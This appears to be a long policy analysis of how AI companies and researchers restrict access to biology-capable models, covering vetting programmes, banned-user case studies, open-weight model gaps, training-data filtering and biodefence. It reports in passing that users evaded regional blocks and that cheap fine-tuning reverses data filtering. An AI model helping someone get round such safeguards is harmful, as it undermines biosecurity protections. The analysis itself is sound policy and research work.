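GPT-Rosalind had a vetting procedure from its first day. It opened to business customers in the United States on 16 April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Anthropic restricted access first and added an exemption for selected researchers later. It launched Fable 5 in June with nearly all biology blocked. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that the company planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme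 for Mythos-class models. Other researchers in biology and chemistry had to keep using the weaker Opus models. In September the programme was still open only by invitation to selected American organisations, according to the trade magazine R&D World.

Life scientists can now apply for an exemption, but for several months most of those the filter blocked could not. Anthropic was developing the programme with the US government, which may explain part of the delay. Even so, a restriction on professionals is much easier to justify if the exemption is ready when the restriction begins.

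The value of an exemption depends on the scientist's work. In Anthropic's test of designing protein binders from scratch, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A protein designer might therefore gain almost as much from an Opus model with relaxed filters as from Mythos. On a broader set of scientific research tasks the gap was much larger, with Mythos scoring 75.3% and Opus 58.7%.

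### Two proposals from outside the companies

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It proposes sorting AI tools trained on biological data into four levels of risk. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. At higher levels, users would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

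The checks would also depend on how people access the tool. A developer that runs the tool on its own computers can monitor users' requests and keep its safeguards in place, so it can safely admit more people than if it let them download the model. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the full model.

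Vetted access gives a developer a milder option than refusing everyone who lacks strong credentials. Carter and Butchello's two main principles are matching restrictions to risk and making access fair. For fairness, they want criteria that legitimate researchers can meet even in unusual circumstances.

A second proposal would have universities and other employers do more of the vetting. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so it makes more sense to check the person designing it. They borrow the method from banks, which must verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

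Under the proposed scheme, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, role and purpose. The company running the tool decides which institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists. Software then compares the tool's output with known pathogens and looks for changes in the researcher's behaviour over time. If a vaccine researcher produced sequences resembling influenza proteins, a reviewer would check her stated purpose and let her continue. The same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondria would prompt a closer investigation. A person would have to review the evidence before the company suspended anyone.

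Feldman and colleagues consider the extra burden minimal, because scientists already need approval for experiments and grants. That is probably true at a large university with staff who handle such requests. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that companies share lists of people and institutions they have excluded, so that a banned user can't move to a competitor. But one company's mistake could then cut an innocent scientist off from every major tool.

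Some banks have dropped charities and money-transfer firms that serve poor countries because checking them cost more than their business was worth. AI companies have a similar reason to turn away small laboratories.

### The five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five biology projects by users Anthropic had banned. The users were working scientists, and they or the services they relied on had got past Anthropic's regional blocks. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and did not assert that they intended harm. None of the projects involved Fable or Mythos models.

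| Research | Possible benefit | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya | Vaccines and treatments | The work was to take place at a military institute |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a pandemic strain | The plan could have produced a virus with greater pandemic potential |
| How viruses in the smallpox family evade immunity | Understanding how to weaken them | The same knowledge could help someone strengthen them |
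| A collection of venom molecules | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the molecules could paralyse |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly new treatments | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

Anthropic's safeguards had mixed results. Its classifier blocked the original request for help with a chikungunya grant application. In the bird flu case, the classifiers on stronger models limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mainly clerical. But Opus 5 drafted the entire smallpox-family grant application in about an hour, and the venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic says this was intentional, because it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these projects involved new molecules that could become medicines.

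The bans did not end all of the activity. Some users regained access or turned to other models.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of use linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but as Gounder points out, Anthropic did not say how many.

### Two readings of the evidence

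Anthropic mainly argues that requests like these do not reveal the user's intent, so a classifier has to either block useful work or let some dangerous work through. It concludes that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities", because they let a company also consider the person and the institution. Anthropic does not treat the cases as a sign that Claude is about to help someone carry out an attack.

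Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the research was not suspicious in itself, since all the pathogens circulate naturally and threaten public health. The US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops, so a military institute that studies them is not necessarily working on weapons. He would judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Another expert, who asked to remain anonymous, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European counterparts.

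In a country where Anthropic allows nobody to use Claude, every scientist who uses it is breaking the rules, including those studying cancer, so breaking them is almost no evidence of intent to cause harm. Hiding a toxin's identity in a progress report is more unusual, but researchers also keep secrets from competitors.

Anthropic is right that a filter can't settle these cases, but its investigators couldn't either. They knew about the researchers' institutions and funding and, in the bird flu case, had thousands of messages to examine. A vetting programme would have collected much the same information. It would also have rejected the scientists in excluded countries because of where they worked, before anyone considered what they were doing. The cases are good evidence that people can get around regional blocks and that filters can't determine intent, but they don't show that vetting can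 determine it.

Vetting also gives a company a named person and institution to hold responsible, and a record of what they did. Those are good reasons to require it for the most dangerous capabilities, but they don't establish that it is the only safe approach for all advanced biology. Carter and Butchello's lighter checks on hosted tools might be enough for much of it.

### Trained insiders and state institutes

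Vetting is most useful against people who cannot pass it. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, strong AI help adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Only about 1,300 of those deaths come from attacks by biologists with doctorates, the group that vetting is meant to let in.

If a company could give its help only to those biologists, it would avoid roughly nine-tenths of the added deaths. That is a best case, because it assumes that no accounts leak and no other model offers the same help. The estimate also assumes that models will become good enough to coach novices through laboratory work, which trials so far have not shown they can do.

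A trained insider is much harder to stop. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have qualified for any of these programmes. Checking his questions against his stated purpose might not have helped, because his job was to study anthrax. Usage records would have been more useful to investigators afterwards, and knowing that they exist may deter some people. Employers probably have the best chance of stopping an insider beforehand, through measures such as the background checks that already cover pathogen work.

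State weapons programmes create a different problem, because the institution that vouches for a scientist may itself be part of the programme. Its staff may vouch honestly if they don't know the work's purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Checking sanctions lists can catch institutes that governments have already identified, but a programme can move its work to one they haven't.

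The alternative is to exclude whole countries. Anthropic blocks Claude in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others, so it does not have to decide which of their institutes are safe. But the block also covers every hospital and university in those countries, and a weapons programme can use another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say whether the other model answered in the chikungunya case. A country block therefore gives the most protection while the blocked model is clearly better than the alternatives.

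Denying scientists access may also leave defenders with less information. Anthropic says that scientists inadvertently reveal details in their conversations that can help governments prepare for threats, and that AI companies can learn things about real research that governments don't know. If these scientists move to a model run in their own country, outside governments will probably learn less about their work. This favours letting ordinary civilian laboratories use weaker models under supervision, but it is not a strong enough reason to give a suspected weapons institute the best model.

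### Who is left out

A doctoral student in an approved American lab can get access to GPT-Rosalind through the scientist who runs the lab, and OpenAI's scheme for its ordinary models may cover supervised teaching. A student whose university hasn't applied has no such option. This matters little for coursework, since public models now answer most of it, but it could matter a lot for a thesis on a virus.

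Independent researchers and small laboratories find it harder to get access. OpenAI's terms are written for organisations with separate staff for sensitive roles and someone responsible for guarding against insider threats. Customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if their misuse of the access leads to a third-party claim. A biologist with a two-person company may not be able to meet these conditions, however harmless her work is. The people on OpenAI's forum who had only personal accounts could not start an application.

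Feldman and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't belong to an institution has little reason to use tools that could help design a pandemic agent. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous tools, but less so for the research models now available, which also analyse genetic data, summarise papers and help scientists write code.

Scientists in poorer countries are at a disadvantage even where no rule excludes them. OpenAI's academic plan covers only American universities, so a public health laboratory in Kenya would need a business agreement. Feldman and colleagues include a biosafety committee and federally funded research among the signs of trustworthiness they suggest, and American institutions are much more likely to have these. Some laboratories in poorer countries may be the first to encounter a new outbreak. In 2012 the American government had no system for sharing the restricted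 H5N1 papers with health officials who needed them, and access rules built around American universities could recreate that problem.

Some rules exclude nearly everyone in a country. Anthropic bars residents of China, Iran, Russia, Sudan and Syria, among others, from its free research credits. Because this rule is based on residence, an Iranian biologist in Boston can still apply. The American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June went further by restricting access for foreign nationals, as the technology news site DIGIT reported, so a scientist's nationality could matter even if her employer and research raised no concerns. The government has since lifted those controls.

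This resembles the Dutch rules on Iranian students, which the country's Supreme Court found discriminatory. The court could examine the government's reasons, but scientists refused by an AI company usually have no comparable body to turn to. The company also seems to publish less about its decisions than the British government does about its vetting of foreign students. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have reported how many biologists it rejects, how long decisions take or which countries the rejected applicants come from, so outsiders can't estimate the burden.

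### Sponsorship, free access and appeals

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher if it vetted the project and supervised the work. This could help many people whose only obstacle is having no employer. But a sponsor would risk its own access if the person misused the tool, so cautious universities might sponsor only people they already knew. Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That would be a mistake unless the institution gave a specific reason, because it may have refused for a reason unrelated to risk, such as a busy legal department.

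A research funder or a national academy of science could sponsor people more fairly, since it could spread the cost of checking them and would have some experience judging unfamiliar projects. Companies could also start new users on a weaker hosted model and expand their access after a period of normal use. A patient attacker could behave well for that long, but the company would then have a record of the account.

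OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to researchers, public health teams and other groups whose work includes modelling outbreaks, tracking disease and developing medical countermeasures. Selected government partners can also get access, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that OpenAI will pay for access by vetted developers who build early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccine tools.

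This is a sensible priority, because a restriction that might slow an attacker can also slow the people preparing for an attack. But it helps only those who pass the vetting, and it favours work with an obvious link to defence. A basic study of how a virus enters cells might contribute more to a future vaccine than a new surveillance app would, but the study's value for defence would be harder to explain in an application.

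Anthropic offers free seats to academic and non-profit laboratories and up to $50,000 in credits per project. When it announced the offer in August, biologists could use the credits only on Opus models. The offer may have saved them money, but it did not give them the capabilities that Anthropic had restricted.

The most important missing remedy is an independent appeal. OpenAI tells rejected applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact its support team if the next step is unclear. Anthropic says its decisions on research credits are "final and binding". Misuse could damage a company's reputation, while losing a customer costs it little, so it has reason to be cautious when deciding whether to reject an application or close an account. Someone outside the company should therefore be able to review those decisions.

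An appeal panel could include a biologist, a security specialist and somebody with experience of research in poorer countries. It would need a deadline for decisions, perhaps 30 days, and the power to restore access with conditions. Companies could tell applicants whether the problem was their identity, institution, purpose or past use without revealing how they detect suspicious behaviour. Companies should not share an exclusion list until such a panel exists, because a scientist listed by mistake could not turn to another company while the first one corrected its error.

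### Testing the unlocked models

Most public tests of refusals measure the models that ordinary users get. Vetted scientists use versions with fewer safeguards, and so would anyone who stole their accounts. Evaluators therefore need to test these versions too, both to judge the danger and to find out whether the vetting is worthwhile. If these versions add little to what the public ones offer, a company could drop some of its checks on scientists.

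*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, although it gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. The critique calls for an independent assessment because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own conclusions. It also recommends letting the model use more computing power during the tests, or at least showing how the scores change as computing power increases. A determined user might use far more computing power on a problem than the testers did.

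OpenAI says it works with outside groups to test its models before release, and it lists government institutes in the United States and Britain among its biosecurity partners. But no federal law requires either company to arrange such tests.

An outside evaluator would have to work under strict security and keep the most dangerous findings private. It could still publish an overall estimate of how much more the unlocked model helps people with different levels of training than the public version does. The estimate would help a company decide which capabilities should require an institution's backing and which it could safely open to a student or an independent biologist after a simple identity check.

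## Open-weight models and the data they learn from

Filters and identity checks apply only to a model that runs on a company's own computers. If an attacker can download a comparable model, these controls burden honest users without stopping the attacker. A hosted model therefore adds risk only to the extent that it can help with things the best open-weight model can't. SecureBio agrees that the best safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive models are freely available.

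The objection holds only if open models are about as good at biology, their safeguards are weaker, and attackers will switch to them more readily than other users. If everyone could switch easily, a student whose question was blocked could also download an open model, and the block would do little harm or good.

The virologist in Taiwan was moving to other services because of refusals, and some of the scientists Anthropic banned turned to other models. But the physician arrested in Gujarat had used ChatGPT and Google, which are among the most familiar tools. A filter on a popular model can still hinder people who use the tools they already know, even if a determined person could get around it.

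### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) warns that this relies on a generous definition of catching up. For example, on the index, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so one can call the result a tie or a lag of more than five months.

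Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the gap a user would notice.

The most careful recent measurements of the gap between open and closed models concern hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two leading Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

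Nobody seems to have published an equally careful estimate of the gap between open and closed models in biology. Reflection compared its Beam model with 12 other open models on the Virology Capabilities Test and related exams, but didn't include any closed models.

What open models can already do matters more for policy than how far they trail closed ones. OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94% of virologists, came out in April 2025 and scores 147.3 on Epoch's general index. The open model Kimi K2.5, released nine months later, scores 148.2. A general score does not guarantee equal skill in virology, but today's best open models are unlikely to be much worse at it than o3. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues more than tripled their accuracy with models from the first half of 2025. Open models can probably now give similar help, so a company that still blocks questions at that level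 is mostly blocking honest users.

Closed models have improved too. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the virology exam, above every expert who had taken it and well above o3's 43.8%. The case for restricting hosted models depends on that difference.

Open-weight models differ from closed ones more in their safeguards than in their abilities. The best open-weight model in SecureBio's BioTIER tests refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and even that overstates the protection, because people who run a model themselves can train it not to refuse. No company sees their questions or can close their accounts. The largest open models need expensive or rented hardware, but Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. An attacker who insists on working privately at home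 therefore has to wait longer for the same abilities than one who is willing to rent computers.

### What a few months are worth

The earlier break-even figure of about 850 fewer expected deaths a year assumed that frontier models would stay proprietary. If open models catch up, a filter on hosted models only delays the danger. The filter would then avert about 280 deaths if open models lagged by four months and about 710 if they lagged by ten, in total rather than per year.

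The benefit recurs if models keep getting more dangerous, because the filter delays each new ability. Suppose each year's new abilities raised expected annual deaths by 850. A constant four-month lag would then avert about 280 deaths a year. This favours focusing restrictions on what hosted models can do that open ones can't, and relaxing them as open models catch up.

A delay is worth more if somebody uses it to prepare. Evaluators can study a hosted model and learn roughly what anyone will be able to download in half a year. Some defences can be updated in that time. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's first biology filter in about two months. Governments tend to be slower. The new American policy on DNA screening was 15 months late, longer than any of these estimates of the lag.

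Restrictions on hosted models may also slow the development of open-weight ones. According to an article in Just Security, Chinese developers build their models partly by distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. Developers can't train on an answer that a filter has blocked, although papers and textbooks would still supply much of the knowledge.

One weakness of using the marginal-risk argument to justify open releases is that small increases in risk can add up. Reflection measured Beam against Kimi K3, and the next developer can measure its model against Beam. If ten releases each gave attackers 5% more help than the last, every developer could truthfully say that it had added little, but the total help would have risen by 63%.

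A developer can avoid this by also testing against a fixed limit. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained one to be as capable as possible in biology, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the altered model still did worse than o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold. OpenAI also compared it with other open models. Testing an altered version is the right approach for an open release, since users can remove the model's safeguards.

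### Leaving knowledge out of a language model

Pretraining data filtering aims to remove hazardous information before a model learns it. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it has already learned, and further training can reverse that. If the model never learned the information, an attacker has to supply it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strict filter dropped every document containing at least two listed terms associated with hazardous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, a milder version used a classifier to review the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

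The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and ran a second version in which a model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

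The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text from the field of biology they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after initial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which a company might do for innocent reasons, quickly undid the main rival method, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge.

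Even a tenfold increase leaves fine-tuning cheap. A later study of protein models estimated that one of these runs would cost about $50 in computing time for someone who already had a suitable collection of text and knew how to use it. Filtering the training data of a model this size may stop a person without those skills, but it can only delay a competent programmer.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right document could read it without the model. That is fair for an expert, but the model could still help a novice by explaining and combining documents, which is much of what Sandbrink thought a chatbot adds to a search engine. If a company hosts the filtered model, this weakness could be useful, because the company could connect the model to a library of sensitive papers that only vetted scientists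 can use.

The harm to students is harder to judge. The strict filter removed about one document in 12, most of them probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. The filter's targets included viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. The filtered model would probably be a poor virology tutor, and a student couldn't fix this gap through an appeal, as they could a wrongful refusal.

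Anthropic has also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third, and it kept its useful abilities. Two-thirds of that margin remained, so filtering would have to be combined with other safeguards even on a hosted model.

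### Models trained on biology itself

Specialised biological models include the design tools that worried Sandbrink. One type, the protein language model, learns to predict hidden parts of a protein and picks up patterns that help scientists estimate what a mutation will do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that biological models need large datasets because scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to write them down.

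Chan and colleagues point out that a model trained on biological data has no concept of a user's intent and can't refuse a request. These models are also usually open, and small enough for many laboratories to modify. Filtering the training data has therefore been the main safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

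How well this works became a more urgent question in September 2025, when scientists reported that they had used genome language models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might one day help to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. These phages pose no direct threat to people, but they showed that a model could help to design a complete virus. By 2026 Guerra and Kaelber were both writing about how to defend against such designs. Missing training data was now one of the few barriers to using these models to design viruses that infect humans.

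Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested that barrier in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, many of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a full protein database and others on filtered copies. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries), and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

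Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting the hidden parts of viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. It also made the two largest models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of these mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it.

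The narrow filter did surprisingly well. At the second-largest model size, it removed only about one entry in 900, compared with one in 21 for the broadest filter, but had more than 60% of the broadest filter's effect on predicting hidden parts. The broad filter's advantage grew in larger models, but a developer who wants to burden as little research as possible has good reason to start with the narrow one.

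But the effect was uneven. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting hidden parts, and for some other families the ability to predict mutations barely changed. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses to begin with. They measured what the models could predict about viral proteins, and no test yet converts those scores into a level of danger.

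Further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 in computing time for the largest model, but the cost rose with model size and might become a real obstacle for much larger models. AISI describes filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson also found that filtering has limits.

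The $80 figure doesn't account for the skill needed to do the work, which used to include some experience in computational biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that agents may increasingly run several biological tools in sequence, from planning an experiment to refining the result. If so, the separation between chatbots, which can refuse requests, and biological models, which can't, will give less protection, because a person could ask an open-weight agent without safeguards to operate the biological model.

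One result does favour controlling the data. When Maiwald and colleagues left some families of viruses out of the training data, the model could not compensate by learning from the others, so an attacker would need data on the particular viruses they wanted to use. Most existing sequences are public and will stay that way, but scientists have yet to produce much of the most revealing data.

### Restricting new data

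*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., February 2026) proposed sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar.

| Level | What it covers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
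| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose downloads are logged and limited |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular project |
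| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Users screened in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Researchers in England already study patients' health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY.

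Bloomfield and colleagues say that the vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0, but give no percentage. As a rough guide, viruses that infect humans supplied 0.11% of the entries in the protein database in Maiwald's study, and all viruses together supplied less than 4.8%. The restricted share would be even smaller, because the rules would apply only to newly created data. *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts* quotes Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the framework's designers, as saying that the concern isn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

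The proposed procedure is better than the one most AI companies offer scientists. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write specific rules, so researchers would not have to guess what is "reasonably anticipated" to be dangerous. Decisions would have a guaranteed deadline and could be appealed. The rules would also cover private laboratories, which American research policies have often left out.

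Advocates of open science have several reasons for concern. Shared data lets researchers check each other's work and combine results from many laboratories, and people who were never on an access list sometimes make discoveries. Bloomfield's group acknowledges that NIH committees can take months to grant access to human genetic data, and that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary. The security measures suggested for the highest levels include facial recognition and tracking how a person types. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI are expensive, and small laboratories would depend on Congress to fund one.

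BDL-1 is also broader than the description "a narrow slice" suggests. It covers viruses that infect eukaryotes, including those of potatoes and tomatoes, so a plant scientist who sequenced a new crop virus might have to put the data behind a login. This would be a light burden, but it would bring little benefit. The case for BDL-4, which covers experimental evidence of what makes a pandemic virus more dangerous, is much stronger.

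An outbreak would test the system hardest. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but the data that reveals an outbreak is produced before anyone declares one. The exemption would therefore have to apply automatically, at least to ordinary sequences, and officials who wanted restrictions would have to argue for them afterwards.

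The framework's upper levels assume that AI needs experimental data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, and that sequences alone reveal much less. This is uncertain, and the researchers who designed bacteriophages relied on sequences. If larger models can learn what they need from sequences that are already public, the framework will restrict new research with little benefit, and its designers say it would then need revision. The narrow version is still worth trying for the most hazardous new experiments, because a rule can keep data from spreading only before it is published.

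### A release that nobody can undo

If data controls worked, they would make it safer to release models openly, which Bloomfield and colleagues count as one of the controls' benefits. Open models are valuable to laboratories, which can adapt them to their own work and run them without sending unpublished results to a company or qualifying for trusted access.

Open models also make scientists less dependent on a few firms. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, everyone who relied on it lost access until July. Nobody can suspend a model that is already on a university's computers in this way. The American export controls of that June and the country blocks that companies impose give foreign scientists a further reason to want tools that no one abroad can cut off.

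Openness also allows outside scrutiny. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) warns that limiting access to biological models may leave policymakers knowing less about what the models can do. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because they had shown how cheaply someone could reverse the safeguard. Both decisions were reasonable, but outsiders can check the O'Brien study much more easily.

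The drawback of open weights is that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it, whereas it can still change a hosted one. If the model turns out to give dangerous help, the developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people use it. The original will still be available years later, when better agents, cheaper hardware and new data may make it more useful to an attacker than it was in any test before release.

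That asymmetry is a good reason to delay release, but not to ban it permanently. A developer can first offer a new model through its own service, let outside evaluators fine-tune it to test worst-case misuse, and publish the weights once they find that it adds nothing serious to what people can already download. For general language models, this would usually delay scientists' access to the weights by a few months. For specialised biological models, the developer is often a university group with no hosting service and no budget for evaluators, so a government that wanted the same caution would have to pay for both.

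## Preparing for biological threats instead of suppressing knowledge

Whatever an attacker manages to learn, a government can still make an attack harder to carry out and an outbreak less deadly. Some researchers think most of the effort should go into this kind of preparation. Their argument has four premises:

- Dangerous knowledge will spread whatever companies and governments do.
- The people who develop tests, drugs and vaccines need the same knowledge.
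- Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents would threaten us even if nobody ever planned an attack.
- Defences work against a disease regardless of where it came from.

If all four are true, effort spent on suppressing knowledge would usually do more good if it went into preparation.

### Who makes the argument

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest version of the argument for preparing for biological threats instead of suppressing knowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

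Kapoor and Narayanan compare limits on AI models with the campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons, which has required treaties, inspectors and even military force. That campaign was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they expect limits on models to provide a few months' delay at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps approve every release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of limits where they would stop.

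They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In biology, they want to target the later steps of an attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures are also restrictions, but they limit what people can obtain and leave people free to read and ask questions.

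Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so they are not arguing against every limit. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already made a general case for adapting society as well as controlling what models can do.

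Biodefence planners have reached a similar view. In 2021 a bipartisan American commission proposed the Apollo Program for Biodefense, which would spend about $10 billion a year developing 15 kinds of technology to defend against all biological threats "no matter what the source". The Atlantic Council's update in July 2026 added AI as the sixteenth priority and recommended using it to spot unusual patterns of disease, design treatments and trace outbreaks to their origin. The update also called for stronger safeguards on models.

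### How strong the premises are

The premise about natural outbreaks has the best evidence. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. In a 2021 paper, Marco Marani and colleagues analysed four centuries of epidemics and put the chance of a similarly severe pandemic at about 2% a year. Multiplying these figures gives an average of 300,000 deaths a year, compared with 14,000 in Righetti's scenario of lone attackers with strong AI help.

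Preparation that cut deaths from such pandemics by 1% would save about 3,000 lives a year, compared with 850 in the earlier break-even example for model restrictions. It would do so even if nobody attempted an attack. But preparation costs governments a lot of money, while a chatbot filter costs them almost nothing.

Published knowledge, such as the 1918 influenza genome, spreads despite restrictions, but this is less true of what nobody has discovered yet. A funder can still decline to pay for an experiment that would show how to make a virus more dangerous.

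People who defend against biological threats need dangerous knowledge, but most of them are professionals whom a company can identify, as OpenAI does when it gives biodefence teams free access. Their needs are therefore at least as strong a reason for fast vetting as for open access for everyone. The exceptions are students who may become defenders later and laboratories that existing access programmes exclude.

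Not every defence works equally well against natural and engineered pathogens. A clean-air system removes natural and engineered viruses in the same way, but a vaccine has to match its target, so an attacker might be able to choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover.

### How DNA screening works

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that suppliers of synthetic DNA learn from each order what the customer wants and who the customer is. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff check the customer's identity and purpose, and they can refuse the order and report it to the police.

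Most customers flagged by a DNA supplier will be innocent, as will most users flagged by a chatbot filter, but the supplier already has the customer's name, address and payment. Making the DNA also takes days, so the supplier has time to call the customer's laboratory.

Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped develop the 2010 American guidance, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that its main weakness is that its designers made much more progress on identifying what people were ordering than on determining what they intended. He would now also consult people who understand logistics and the relationship between customers and vendors.

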